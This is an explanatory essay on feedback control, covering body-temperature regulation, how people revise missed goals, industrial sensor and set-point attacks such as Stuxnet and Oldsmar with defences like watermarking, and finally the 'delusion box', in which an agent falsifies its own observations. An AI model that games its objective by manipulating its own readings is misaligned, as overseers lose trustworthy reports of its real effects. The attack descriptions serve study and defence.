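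Mammals that are short of oxygen often cool down, which reduces how much oxygen they need. Physiologists call a regulated fall like this *anapyrexia*, to distinguish it from the cooling of an animal that is trying to stay warm and failing. Behaviour helps to tell the two apart, since an animal with a lowered target has no reason to look for heat. Romanovsky describes a related case in which rats in shock from a bacterial toxin move to a cold place.

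In fever and anapyrexia, the body's target temperature changes to serve another purpose, just as a driver's steering target moves to keep the car on the road. A fever helps the immune system, and anapyrexia saves oxygen or food.

### What limits each route

Warming the body takes energy, and a small animal loses heat quickly. The mice in the cooled room kept their core temperature steady, but their skin cooled by ten degrees. A starving animal may not have enough energy to warm itself through shivering and brown fat, which is one reason torpor is useful.

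A false signal from the skin competes with signals from sensors elsewhere. The menthol solution in the 2011 experiment was tens of thousands of times more concentrated than the level at which TRPM8 begins to respond, though presumably much less menthol reached the nerves. Even so, core temperature rose by only 1.3 °C. Gavva and colleagues propose that a change in core temperature activates other sensors, which then counteract the change, but they say that nobody has yet demonstrated this. Their results fit this idea. When they gave rats the same dose of a blocker on four successive days, core temperature averaged 0.52 °C below that of untreated rats on the first day and about 0.3 °C below on each of the others.

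Sometimes one group of sensors overrides conflicting signals from the others. When experimenters heat a ram's scrotum, its core temperature can fall by several degrees, which doesn't happen when they heat the same area of skin on its trunk. *Revisiting Concepts of Thermal Physiology* (Mitchell, Maloney and colleagues, 2025) describes why the rest of the system doesn't correct this as an open question. The scrotal sensors are accurate, but the response to them makes the rest of the body too cold.

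Harm depends on the actual temperature, whether or not the person feels the heat. Drugs that block TRPV1, a heat sensor, have raised people's heat tolerance by 2–4 °C. Gavva and colleagues report that the makers of one such drug, MK-2295, appear to have abandoned it because people taking it risked injuring themselves on hot things.

The body also has much less room above its normal temperature than below it. Romanovsky puts the upper limit for survival a few degrees above normal, possibly because regulatory proteins lose their shape, and the lower limit a few tens of degrees below, where water freezes. This makes a lowered target safer than a raised one, at least for a while. After the Q-neuron state, Takahashi and colleagues found no damage in the brain, heart, kidneys, liver or muscles, and the five mice given behavioural tests performed as well as five controls. *Circadian rhythms remain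 temperature compensated during a Q neuron–induced hibernation-like state* (2026) reports that the body clock also kept time in the cold.

Lowering the target is limited more by how long the animal can sustain it than by tissue damage. The mice ate little and burned mostly fat, and their weight was lowest a week after the injection. Natural daily torpor in mice lasts less than 24 hours, and hibernating ground squirrels interrupt their torpor with periods of arousal, as *Turn it off and on again* describes. Another limit is that the animal still responds to severe cold, as the shivering at 12 °C shows.

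### Whether there is a set-point to move

Romanovsky argues that the body has no single target temperature. On the older view, the brain combines all its temperature signals into one average, compares it with a stored reference and triggers responses. Romanovsky rejects this because nobody has found the network that would do it, and because the responses are too independent of one another. Each has its own nerve pathway and starts at its own combination of skin and deep-body temperatures. These thresholds can move separately. In shock from bacterial toxin, the brain temperature at which a rat begins producing extra heat falls by 2 °C, while the threshold for widening its tail vessels falls by a few tenths of a degree or not at all.

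The responses could still work together without a coordinator, because each one changes the temperature that the others depend on. If narrowing the skin's blood vessels keeps the body warm enough, its temperature never falls to the level at which shivering starts. Romanovsky calls the temperature at which the body settles a *balance point*, which is a settling point of the kind Byrnes mentions.

Many physiologists have accepted much of this. *The thermoregulation system and how it works* (2018) presents a "dynamic federation" of independent loops as the consensus. In *Thermoregulatory roles of preoptic area histamine H1 receptor-expressing neurons*, Piñol, Valeri and colleagues (2026) found a further separation. Inhibiting one group of preoptic neurons in mice reduced the normal rise in body temperature at night but didn't change fever or the responses to cold and heat. *Temperature as a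 Metabolic Signal Linking Neural and Endocrine Circuits* (2026) still describes the preoptic area as a functional "comparator", but reports that damage there disrupts the automatic responses and largely spares the search for warmth. If the preoptic area holds a reference, animals seem not to need it to seek warmth, which is the behaviour they use first.

In their reply, Mitchell and colleagues keep the term "set-point" but apply it to each response separately. A panting animal's set-point is the body temperature at which it starts to pant. In hot weather, its temperature rises above that point until panting removes heat as fast as the body gains it, then stays there. If its temperature fell back to the set-point, the panting would stop while the weather was still hot. Proportional control with set-points would therefore produce a balance point, so a balance point doesn't rule out set-points.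 In the calculation for the normal mouse, the set-point was 36.3 °C and the balance point 35.7 °C.

Mitchell and colleagues also think the body regulates an integrated temperature, combined from many places including the skin. This is a larger disagreement with Romanovsky, who thinks no such computation is necessary. The measurements of Q neurons can't settle it. The model fitted to those measurements assumes a single set-point and finds the best-fitting value, but several loops whose starting points had all moved down together could produce much the same line.

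If set-points are the temperatures at which separate responses start, the body can still change its target, since torpor and fever move many of these temperatures in the same direction. But changing the target becomes harder to distinguish from changing the sensor. Tajino and colleagues describe TRPM8 as inactive above 28.4 °C and, below it, as having an output proportional to 28.4 minus the skin temperature. The channel does the comparison itself, so there is no separate reading to check against a separate target. Menthol makes cold-sensitive nerve fibres respond at warmer temperatures, and this could equally well be described as a false reading or a raised target.

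## People who fall short of a goal: more effort, rejected feedback or a lower goal

A runner who aims to cover 1,500 metres in four minutes and takes 4:10 has an error of ten seconds. The target and the reading are easier to tell apart here than in a mouse's cold sensors, because the runner chose the target and the reading comes from a stopwatch. The runner can train harder, decide the stopwatch was wrong, aim for 4:10 next time or stop caring about the time.

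Kluger and DeNisi (1996), in *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, propose a theory of how people respond to "feedback interventions", meaning information about how well they did a task. People compare the feedback with a standard, and a gap between the two gets their attention. They may then work harder, reject the feedback, change the standard or abandon it. Kluger and DeNisi expect more effort when the goal is clear, the person is committed to it and eventual success seems likely.

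Training harder is the world route, and aiming for 4:10 is the reference route. Rejecting the feedback is the sensor route, if we take the reading to be the runner's own belief about how fast they are. A runner who blames the timekeeper can keep believing they can run a four-minute time. This can be self-deception, but if the timekeeper did stop the watch late, the runner who ignores the result is correcting for a bad sensor, like the occupant who felt cold and ignored the thermostat's display.

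A person can also abandon the goal, which fits none of the three routes. The runner who does this still takes 4:10 and knows it, but no longer compares that time with any target, just as a thermostat stops comparing temperatures when somebody switches it off. Unlike the thermostat, the runner can then spend time and effort on something else.

### Feedback that makes performance worse

Kluger and DeNisi pooled 607 comparisons from 131 studies of feedback, with 12,652 participants and 23,663 observations. Feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, so a typical person who received it did better than about 66% of those who didn't. But feedback lowered performance in 38% of the comparisons.

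Their explanation is that feedback can direct attention to the details of the task, the motivation for doing it or the self, and that it helps less the closer attention comes to the self. People who are wondering whether they are clever are presumably not thinking about the task. Feedback that threatened self-esteem had an average effect of only 0.08, compared with 0.47 for feedback that posed little threat. Feedback that included praise had an average effect of 0.09, compared with 0.34 for feedback without it.

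These figures measure performance, not which of the four responses people chose. People could do worse because they lowered their goal, rejected the feedback or were distracted. In a later summary, *Feedback Interventions*, Kluger and DeNisi call feedback one of the most widely applied psychological interventions, despite its highly variable effects.

Estimates of feedback's effect in education used to be much higher. The Center for Evidence-Based Management cites an effect size of 0.73 from John Hattie's review of 23 meta-analyses. In *The Power of Feedback Revisited*, Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie (2020) analyzed 435 individual studies and found an effect size of 0.48, which is close to Kluger and DeNisi's average.

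### How far people move their goals

Psychologists made conflicting predictions about how people change a goal after missing it. Charles Carver and Michael Scheier's version of control theory implies that people who fall behind will set a harder goal next time, to catch up. Albert Bandura's social cognitive theory implies that they will set an easier one, because failure makes people less confident.

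The evidence fits Bandura's prediction better. Theobald, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *How (much) do people revise their goals after success and failure?* that people generally raise their goals after success and lower them after failure. Across 29 effects, the correlation between the size of the gap and the change in the goal averaged 0.51, ranging from 0.08 to 0.83. People revised their goals more after success than after failure, though few of the studies measured the two separately. People who have just met a goal often create a new error by raising it, whereas a thermostat never raises its own setting.

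Carver and Scheier's prediction seems to hold when smaller goals add up to a larger one. A student who has to summarise 70 pages in ten days but manages only four on the first day must then average more than seven a day, so the daily goal has to rise. Campion and Lord (1982), in *A Control Systems Conceptualization of the Goal-Setting and Changing Process*, followed students through a course's exams and found that many who missed their target on one exam raised it for the next. They usually lowered their goal for the whole course only after failing repeatedly. In Powers's terms, a higher loop held the course goal and set the exam targets, and the course goal was the last to change.

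In *Goal regulation across time*, Ilies and Judge (2005) ran experiments on six groups of people, who each did a task eight times, and gave some of them manipulated feedback. People lowered their goals after bad feedback and raised them after good feedback, and their mood accounted for a substantial part of the link between feedback and goals. One task, however, asked people how many words they thought they would be able to produce. That expectation should fall after a bad result even if their ambitions haven't changed.

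Deadlines also affect whether people lower their goals. Donovan and Williams (2003), in *Missing the mark*, followed 100 college track and field athletes over an eight-week season. Athletes who had missed a goal were more likely to lower it in the second half of the season than in the first, when there was still time to improve.

The average correlation of 0.51 probably makes the response to failure look stronger than it is. Researchers usually measure revision as the new goal minus the old one, and the gap as performance minus the old goal. Because the old goal appears in both, an unusually ambitious goal tends to be followed by a large shortfall and then a large drop in the goal, even if the person ignores the result. If the old goal, the performance and the new goal were unrelated random numbers with the same spread, the correlation would still be 0.5. The problem is smaller with real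 goals because they carry over from one round to the next. The experiments with manipulated feedback still support the direction of the effect.

Lin, FitzGibbon and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamic Interplay Between Goal Setting, Performance, and Emotions in Self-Regulated Learning*, used a model that allows for the carry-over. They paid 357 adults to do three-digit sums in 20 two-minute blocks and set a new goal before each one. In the model, the next goal depends on a baseline, the previous goal, the person's emotions and the gap between result and goal. The weight on the gap was 0.483 after failure and 0.273 after success, so somebody who missed by four sums would set a goal about two sums lower than otherwise. The gap therefore had a stronger effect after failure, whereas in the meta-analysis success had the stronger effect.

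The bonus scheme may partly explain why people lowered their goals. Participants who reached their goal earned ten bonus points for every sum in it, and those who missed it earned none. Someone with eight correct answers would earn 80 bonus points if their goal was eight, but none if it was nine. Lowering a goal was therefore partly a sensible bet, and people did set cautious goals, with an average goal of 7.1 and an average result of 8.4.

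Students preparing for an important exam hardly lowered their daily goals after missing them. Theobald, Breitwieser and colleagues (2021), in *Achievement emotions mediate the link between goal failure and goal revision*, tracked German medical students for 40 days as they worked through old exam questions. When students missed their goal, they fell short by about 49 questions on average but lowered the next day's goal by only about three, and by less when they felt angry. Lin and colleagues analysed 305 students from the same project and found that a bigger shortfall predicted a slightly higher goal, after allowing for students' baseline goals and the carry-over from one day's goal to the next. The two results are compatible because goals on the failed days averaged 107 questions, well above the usual 92, so some fall was likely even if students weren't reacting to failure.

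### Drift to low performance

In *Thinking in Systems* (2008), the environmental scientist Donella Meadows describes how performance can decline when people keep adjusting a standard to their results, a pattern she calls "drift to low performance". The standard depends on past performance, but people tend to remember the bad results and dismiss the good ones as flukes, so the standard slips. The gap between performance and the standard then looks smaller, and people do less to close it. Performance falls further, and the standard falls again. Because the decline is gradual, people forget how much better things used to be.

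Suppose someone starts with a goal of 100, always falls 10% short, and sets each new goal halfway between the last goal and the result. The first result is 90, so the second goal is 95. The goal drops by 5% each round.

| Round | Goal | Result | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| 2 | 95 | 85.5 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 90.3 | 81.2 | 9.0 |
| 10 | 63.0 | 56.7 | 6.3 |
| 20 | 37.7 | 34.0 | 3.8 |

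By round 20 the result has fallen by more than 60%. The error has fallen by the same proportion, so a manager who looked only at the error would see steady improvement.

The thermostat whose target moved halfway towards the reading still kept the room fairly warm, because the target always lay between the reading and the original 20. In Meadows's drift, each new goal is based on the last one instead. The original 100 isn't used after the first round, so it doesn't limit how far later goals can fall.

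The drift also depends on how much a lower goal lowers the result. If the result stayed at 90 whatever the goal, the goal would sink to 90 and stop there. In an arithmetic task, Lin and colleagues found that a goal one sum lower predicted about 0.43 fewer correct answers in the next block. If we apply that figure to the example and ignore any carry-over between rounds, the goal and the result meet at about 82.5. This is still a loss, but a much smaller one than in the table.

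There is evidence that people base their goals partly on past results. In *A formal model of goal revision in approach and avoidance contexts*, Gee, Neal and Vancouver (2018) had 60 people set and revise goals in an air traffic control simulation. Their model assumes that people start from an updated expectation of how well they will do, then adjust up or down according to their taste for risk. Someone who sets goals this way will lower them if their results keep getting worse. In this study, goals and results both rose over the 20 blocks, since participants beat their goals more often than they missed them.

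Meadows proposes two remedies. The first is to keep the standard absolute, whatever the results. In the example, the goal stays at 100, the result stays at 90 and the shortfall of 10 remains as a reminder. The second is to let the best results raise the standard, so that the same feedback pulls performance up. If results ranged from 80% to 105% of the goal, and the goal rose to match each record but never fell, each record would raise it by up to 5%.

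Both remedies stop people from lowering the goal, but people may then turn to another way of removing the error. Someone who never meets a fixed standard has a lasting reason to reject the feedback or quit, and may be tempted to report a false result. Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004), in *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, found that people who had missed a specific goal were more likely to overstate their performance than people who had only been asked to do their best, especially if they had missed it narrowly. If a standard is based on records, one lucky result can also set a level that nobody reaches again.

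### The case for giving up

Some goals are out of reach, and people who hold on to them tend to fare worse. In *Adaptive Self-Regulation of Unattainable Goals*, Carsten Wrosch and colleagues (2003) asked people, including students, older adults and parents of children with cancer, how easily they stop trying when they have to drop an important goal and how readily they find a new one. Those who found it easier to let go and find new goals tended to report greater wellbeing. In *You've Gotta Know When to Fold 'Em*, Miller and Wrosch (2007) followed 90 adolescents for a year. Those who had difficulty letting go of unattainable goals showed rising levels of C-reactive protein, a sign of inflammation in the blood.

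The average benefit of abandoning a goal looks modest. Barlow, Wrosch and McGrath (2020) pooled 31 samples in *Goal adjustment capacities and quality of life*. The ability to let go of goals had a correlation of only 0.08 with quality of life, which corresponds to less than 1% of the variation between people. The ability to take up new goals had a correlation of 0.19, or nearly 4% of the variation. This supports treating abandonment separately from changing the target, since much of its value seems to depend on what the person does next.

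Because the questionnaire is about how people react when they *have* to stop pursuing a goal, a high score doesn't distinguish somebody who gives up at the right time from somebody who gives up too early. The correlations also don't establish that letting go makes people happier, because unhappy people may find it harder to let go.

### Sour grapes

Jon Elster, a political theorist, gave the classic argument for distrusting this kind of contentment in *Sour Grapes* (1983). The title comes from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls such a preference *adaptive*. The fox has come to want only what it can get, through a process it neither chose nor noticed. Elster was criticizing utilitarianism, which judges a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. By that standard, keeping the fox from grapes it no longer wants does no harm, and a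 society could rate well by teaching poor people to want very little.

In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), the economist Amartya Sen describes a 1944 survey of widows and widowers near Calcutta, taken the year after the Bengal famine. Among the widowers, 48.5% said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5% of the widows did. Sen doubted that the widows were healthier. They had probably learned to expect little. Their answers alone can't show whether they had a lower standard for good health or had stopped noticing their symptoms. A medical examination would at least reveal the illness.

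Elster's argument weakens part of Wrosch's evidence. People rate their lives against some standard, so lowering the standard can raise the rating without any change in the life. The blood test is better evidence because C-reactive protein doesn't depend on what the adolescents thought they deserved. But Elster does accept some lowering of goals. He contrasts the fox with people who deliberately shape their wants around what they can have, and he regards their choice as compatible with autonomy.

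Whether it is reasonable to lower a goal depends partly on what else changes. A runner with a heart condition can give up the four-minute target and still think that four minutes is a better time than 4:10, whereas the fox that can't reach the grapes decides they are sour. It also depends on the reason for the change. A doctor would advise a runner with that condition to give up the target even if the runner had just met it, but a runner who lowers the target only because missing it hurts has learned nothing new about what is possible. A lower target may also serve something the runner cares about more, such as avoiding injury, in which case a higher control loop is adjusting the target as it normally would.

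Even a goal lowered for good reason can later become too low. Injuries heal and training improves, but a runner who settles for 4:10 and paces every race to match will not find out that four minutes has become possible. The runner could check by keeping the old target in the training diary and running flat out once or twice a season.

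## Industrial plants: false sensor readings and altered set-points

An intruder in an industrial plant can falsify a sensor's reading or alter a set-point. A runner who blames the stopwatch or settles for a slower time chooses the equivalent response, but the intruder imposes these changes on the plant's controller. Neither change benefits the controller, so these cases show what each safeguard can detect without raising the question of the controller's motives.

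In a typical plant, a controller reads sensors for quantities such as pressure, level and flow, and operates valves, pumps and motors. Operators monitor the process and change set-points on control-room screens. These screens usually get their figures from the controller's memory, so operators depend on the controller as well as the sensors. Many plants also have a separate protection system, which acts only when a measurement becomes dangerous.

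An intruder can interfere at any of these points. *Graph-Native Attention Acceleration for Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) gives examples including a constant 2 °C offset on a temperature sensor, a slow drift in a flow measurement, a valve held in one position, false set-point commands and disabled safety interlocks. A stuck valve usually leaves an error that shows on the screen, so an intruder who wants to stay hidden must also falsify a reading.

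### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, was malicious software aimed at the gas centrifuges in Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. These machines spin uranium gas at very high speed, and their rotors break easily. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes two attacks, an early one on the gas pressure and a later one on the rotors' speed.

In the pressure attack, the malware recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor values and fed them in a loop to the plant's own control program, the alarm software and the control-room screens. Smaller controllers normally opened exhaust valves when the pressure rose too high. Langner thinks, with some uncertainty, that the malware changed the calibration of their sensors so that any pressure registered as normal. Like the thermostat with the clamped reading, these controllers had no error to act on, and the valves stayed shut. *Stuxnet 0.5*, the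 security company Symantec's analysis of the early version, adds that the malware blocked operators who tried to change the valves themselves.

The speed attack raised the rotors from their normal 63,000 revolutions per minute to 84,600 for 15 minutes. About a month later, it slowed them almost to a stop and sped them up again. Throughout, the power supplies that drive the motors held whatever speed the controller set. The attack changed their target speed and showed the operators false readings, so it combined the reference route with the sensor route.

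Analysts disagree about how the false speeds reached the screens. According to *W32.Stuxnet Dossier*, also from Symantec, the malware recorded earlier speeds and played them back to the monitoring software. Langner calls this a common misconception. He says that only the pressure attack used a recording, and that in the speed attack the malware suspended the normal control program, leaving the last normal speeds in the controller's memory. He also isn't sure that the plant displayed rotor speeds at all. The table follows his version.

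| Where the signal went | Pressure attack | Speed attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plant's control program | Recorded sensor values | Nothing, as the program was suspended |
| Control-room screens | Recorded sensor values | Speeds from before the attack |
| Exhaust-valve controllers | Probably a false normal pressure | True pressure |

A screen that compared the displayed speed with the normal one would have shown zero error both when the rotors ran 21,600 revolutions per minute too fast and when they were nearly at rest. The displayed speed no longer depended on the actual speed, so watching it more closely wouldn't have helped. Langner points out that staff in the centrifuge hall could have heard the change if they had taken off their ear protection.

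Noticing might not have been enough. The dossier warns that the suspended program may have included the plant's routine for a safe shutdown.

How much damage Stuxnet did is uncertain. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* reports that a major problem hit at least 11 cascades, or groups of linked centrifuges, between November 2009 and late January 2010. But up to 10% of these centrifuges broke each year in normal use, which would make sabotage easier to hide, and Langner accepts that the problem could have had another cause.

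### Oldsmar

On the afternoon of 5 February 2021, an operator at the water treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida, saw the cursor move across his screen and the set-point for sodium hydroxide rise from 100 parts per million to 11,100. The plant uses this chemical to control acidity, but it causes burns at high concentrations. The operator immediately restored the set-point. He had noticed someone using the computer remotely that morning but thought little of it, since supervisors often did. *Cyberattack on Florida water treatment facility should prompt security assessments* (American Society of Civil Engineers, 2021) reports this account, which officials gave at the time.

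Nobody falsified a reading in this case. If the dosing equipment had reached 11,100, an accurate sensor reading would have matched the target, and the error would have been zero.

Later reports cast doubt on whether there was an intruder. The FBI told CyberScoop in 2023 that it had been unable to confirm a targeted intrusion (*Did someone really hack into the Oldsmar, Florida, water treatment plant?*). Al Braithwaite, the former city manager, called the episode a "non-event". According to Route Fifty's *Florida city water cyber incident allegedly caused by employee error* (2023), he said that an employee had clicked the wrong buttons and that the matter was over in two minutes. An information-sharing body for water utilities had earlier suggested a typing mistake. Someone who meant to change 100 to 111 but didn't delete the old zeros would have entered 11100. MITRE's *Oldsmar Treatment Plant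 Intrusion*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attacks, is now marked as deprecated. The sheriff's office told CyberScoop that its case was still open.

The typing explanation fits the odd number well, but it doesn't explain why the operator described a remote user. The effect on the water is the same either way. A check on the number would stop both an intruder and a typing mistake, while better passwords would stop only an intruder.

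A person looking at the screen stopped the change. CISA's advisory, *Compromise of U.S. Water Treatment Facility*, reports that staff corrected the dose before the software had raised an alarm. Braithwaite said at the time that there were also pH alarms throughout the system (KPBS, 2021). Those alarms should have caught the change because a pH sensor measures the water itself, and its alarm limits stay the same when somebody changes the target for lye. Staff would probably also have had time to respond. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), which assumes there was an intruder, cites officials' estimate that the change would have taken 24 to 36 hours to affect the supply. These backups weren't needed that day, so the evidence for them comes from officials' statements.

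### Models and spare sensors

A computer model of a plant can predict each reading from the readings before it and the commands sent since. The gap between the actual reading and the prediction is the *residual*. If a pump has been filling a tank for ten minutes and the level reading hasn't moved, the residual grows and a detector raises an alarm. Every plant has some noise, so the alarm threshold has to be set above small residuals.

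*Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) tested a detector of this kind on recordings from SWaT and WADI, two test plants built with real water equipment. The SWaT recording covers seven days of normal running and four with attacks, according to *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (2026). The detector was rated by its F1 score, which combines the share of attack data it finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect score is 1. On SWaT it scored 0.832 and found 76.6% of the attack data, which implies that about 91% of its alarms were correct. On WADI it scored 0.615, partly because three of the 15 attacks there shifted readings by less than the normal noise.

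A replayed recording is harder to detect than these figures suggest. Readings recorded from the plant obey its physics, and the controller responds to them with much the same commands as before, so the predictions agree with the recording. Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues show in *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems* that, under certain common control rules, the chance of an alarm during a replay eventually settles at the ordinary false-alarm rate, which makes the detector useless against the replay. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) finds that such detectors may also fail in nonlinear plants.

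A second sensor helps against faults, as the second thermometer did with the lamp. If two sensors fail independently, each on one day in a thousand, both will fail on the same day about once in a million days. But an intruder who can falsify one may be able to falsify both, and then that figure no longer applies. In the pressure attack at Natanz, several related sensors would have revealed the rising pressure, so the malware had to falsify their readings too. Langner notes that these sensors used the same products and logic, so the attackers could reuse their method. He adds that designers never intended the redundancy in industrial safety systems to withstand a cyber attack. A second measurement is safer if it works differently from the first, as a pH sensor does from a lye meter, or a technician's ears from a speed display.

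Comparing supervisory records with control-level records can also expose some attacks. *Recovering Process Variables from Industrial Network Traffic via Search-Based Optimization* (2026) includes test attacks in which the supervisory records look normal while the control-level records show the manipulated values. The comparison would not reveal a false reading that entered at the sensor and reached both sets of records.

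### Signed messages

A sensor can sign its messages by attaching a code calculated from the reading and a secret key. The controller repeats the calculation, and if an intruder has changed the reading on the way, the codes don't match. Including the time in the message prevents anyone from replaying an old one.

A signature on a reading guarantees only that the sensor sent it in that form. Weerakkody and colleagues give the example of an attacker who heats a temperature sensor directly. The sensor then signs a false reading. Signatures between the sensors and the controller would also have done little against Stuxnet, whose code ran inside the controller and could alter readings after they arrived. A signature on a set-point command shows which account sent it, but it would still be valid if someone had used a stolen password or mistyped the value.

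### Watermarks

In 2009, the engineers Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed a test for replayed readings. The controller adds a small random signal, the *watermark*, to its commands, and a detector checks whether the signal's effect appears in the readings. Weerakkody and colleagues compare this to a cryptographic method in which one party sends a random number and the other must include it in the reply to prove that the reply is fresh.

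Suppose a controller keeps the water in a tank at 50 cm. Once a minute it reads the level and pumps water in or out to bring it to 50 cm plus a watermark, chosen at random as +1 or −1 cm. Ignoring noise, each new reading should be 50 plus the latest watermark. An intruder then replaces the live readings with yesterday's, which contain yesterday's watermarks. The last column shows a different attack, in which someone with a valid login raises the target to 80 cm, although the tank is safe only up to 70.

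| Minute | Today's watermark | Live reading | Replayed reading | Live reading, target raised to 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 51 | 51 | 81 |
| 2 | −1 | 49 | 49 | 79 |
| 3 | −1 | 49 | 51 | 79 |
| 4 | +1 | 51 | 49 | 81 |
| 5 | +1 | 51 | 51 | 81 |
| 6 | −1 | 49 | 51 | 79 |

The replayed readings differ from the prediction by 2 cm in minutes 3, 4 and 6. Yesterday's watermark has a one in two chance of matching today's each minute, so a recording has a one in 64 chance of passing for six minutes and about a one in a million chance for 20. Without a watermark, the live and recorded readings would both be 50 every minute, and nobody could tell them apart.

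The raised target passes the test every time. The detector accounts for the extra 30 cm that the controller has pumped in, so its prediction of 80 cm plus the watermark matches the sensor reading. The test correctly confirms that the readings come from this tank at this moment, but it doesn't check whether 80 cm is a safe level.

A slowly growing sensor offset can also go undetected. If the sensor drifts over several days until it reads 10 cm too low, the controller will fill the tank to 60 cm, as if someone had raised the target by 10, and the watermark will still show up in the readings. The drift goes undetected because nothing in this tank except the sensor reading depends on the level. If the tank drained faster when it was fuller, a false level would lead to wrong predictions of how fast it drains, and the error would show up in the residual. For plants with one input and one output,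 *Secure Control of Networked Cyber-Physical Systems* (Satchidanandan and Kumar) offers a watermarking technique meant to prevent a malicious sensor from adding significant distortion undetected.

Weerakkody and colleagues are less optimistic about watermarking when an attacker knows the plant's equations. Such an attacker can add a false signal that doesn't depend on the controller's commands, which leaves the watermark intact. The researchers propose attaching extra equipment whose behaviour keeps changing according to a secret sequence, so that the attacker would have to falsify its sensors too. In simulations, this exposed an attacker who knew only the statistics of the changes, but not one who knew the changes themselves.

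Watermarking also assumes that the intruder can't read the commands. Stuxnet's code sat between the plant's control program and the machinery, so it could have read a watermark added by that program. With a good enough model of the plant, the attackers could then have added the expected response to the watermark to their recorded sensor readings.

Another drawback is that the watermark disturbs the plant constantly, even when no one is attacking it. In a simulation of four linked water tanks, Weerakkody and colleagues used a watermark that raised a combined measure of deviations from the target and the effort of correcting them by 30%, with the detector's false-alarm rate at 5%. Mo, Chabukswar and Sinopoli (2014), in *Detecting Integrity Attacks on SCADA Systems*, give up some control performance to get the best chance of detection. Liu, Mo and colleagues (2019), in *An Online Approach to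 Physical Watermark Design*, extend the calculation to plants whose properties the designer doesn't know in advance.

Newer systems vary the watermark's strength during operation. In *DynaMark*, Aftabi, Hanchate and colleagues (2025) trained a program to keep the watermark weak in normal operation and strengthen it when the readings look suspicious. On an emulator of a Siemens machine-tool controller, the system detected the replay almost immediately in every run of the main comparison. The result depended somewhat on the training, and the estimated probability of an attack during the replay averaged 0.86 across separately trained versions. On a real motor, the estimate reached 1 within five samples of the start of the replay.

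*Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to camera images. A simulated robot arm had to reach a target while avoiding a person's moving arm, and the attack replaced the live video with an earlier recording. With a watermark in the robot's movements, the detector caught 29 of 30 replays after a median of 1.23 seconds, compared with none without the watermark. In a separate test, the robot came within 3 cm of the person in 20 of 30 attacked runs, but in none when the detector could trigger an automatic stop. The stop relied on the sensors that report the arm's own position and speed, which the researchers assumed had not been tampered with.

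The detector also raised false alarms in 6 of 30 runs without an attack, which is a serious problem where attacks are rare. If 10 of every 1,000 runs were under attack, the detector would catch nearly all 10 but raise about 198 false alarms. Roughly one alarm in 21 would be real, and staff would soon be tempted to ignore the alarms.

### Limits on set-points

The watermark test doesn't detect an altered target, so a plant needs a separate check on its targets. The simplest check is a software limit. If the system at Oldsmar had blocked any lye setting above, say, 200 parts per million, it would have rejected 11,100 no matter who typed it. But Idaho National Laboratory explains that the plant allowed a wide range because it treats brackish groundwater, and the dose depends on the water's chemistry at the time. A tight limit would sometimes have blocked the right dose.

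A limit on the size of each change would leave the full range available and still catch a number entered with two extra zeros. An intruder could evade the limit with a series of small changes, unless the software also limited the total change over a day. The plant could also require a second person to approve large changes. That would catch a slip if the second person reads the number, and stop an intruder who controls only one account. CISA recommends a similar check for remote access, in which someone at the plant would have to confirm before a remote user could do more than view the screen.

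An intruder who has taken over the software can remove any limit stored in it. CISA therefore also recommends physical limits, such as a chemical pump or reservoir too small to deliver a dangerous dose. If the target were set to 11,100 parts per million, a pump that could supply at most 200 would run at full capacity, and the large remaining error would itself be a warning. Small utilities with little expertise in computer security can work out the largest possible dose from the size of the pump. Someone could still set the target to zero and leave the water untreated. No pump size prevents this, so a pH alarm would have to detect it.

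## The delusion box: an agent that can choose its own observations

The controllers at Natanz only reacted to the readings they received, so an intruder had to supply false ones. An agent that predicts the results of several plans and picks the best could decide to falsify its own readings. Whether it does depends largely on which prediction it scores.

### A thermostat that plans

Suppose a room is at 5 °C, and a thermostat with a target of 20 °C can choose among three plans. It can do nothing, run the heater until the room reaches 20 °C, or switch on a lamp beside its sensor, which makes the sensor read 20 °C but leaves the room at 5 °C. Running the heater carries a total penalty of 3, and switching on the lamp carries a penalty of 0.1. A plan's score is minus the distance from the target in degrees, minus the penalty.

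| Plan | Predicted room | Predicted reading | Cost | Score by reading | Score by room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 5 | 0 | −15 | −15 |
| Heater | 20 | 20 | 3 | −3 | −3 |
| Lamp | 5 | 20 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −15.1 |

If the score uses the predicted reading, the lamp scores higher than the heater, at −0.1 compared with −3. If it uses the predicted room temperature, the heater still scores −3, but the lamp scores −15.1, slightly worse than doing nothing.

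The planner makes the same predictions in both cases. It correctly predicts that the lamp will leave the room cold, so a better model of the room wouldn't change its choice.

A planner scored on its reading would still use the heater if the penalty for using the lamp were more than 3, but only until it found a trick with a lower penalty. *Environmental goals*, on the explanatory website Arbital, gives the example of an agent that gets a reward when it perceives an apricot on a plate. The designers expect only a real apricot to produce that perception, but a sufficiently capable agent could produce it in other ways.

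### Three agents that use the box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagine a device that lets an agent replace its observations with any others. They call it the *delusion box*. At each step the agent sends out an ordinary action and a program for the box. The world's response passes through that program before it reaches the agent:

observation = d(output of the world)

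Here d is the program the agent has chosen. At the start, d leaves everything unchanged.

The agents are variations on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, which considers every computer program that could have produced its observations so far and gives shorter programs more weight. No computer could run it exactly. It values an action by averaging over the observations that might follow:

value of action a = Σ P(o | history, a) × value of the history extended by a and o

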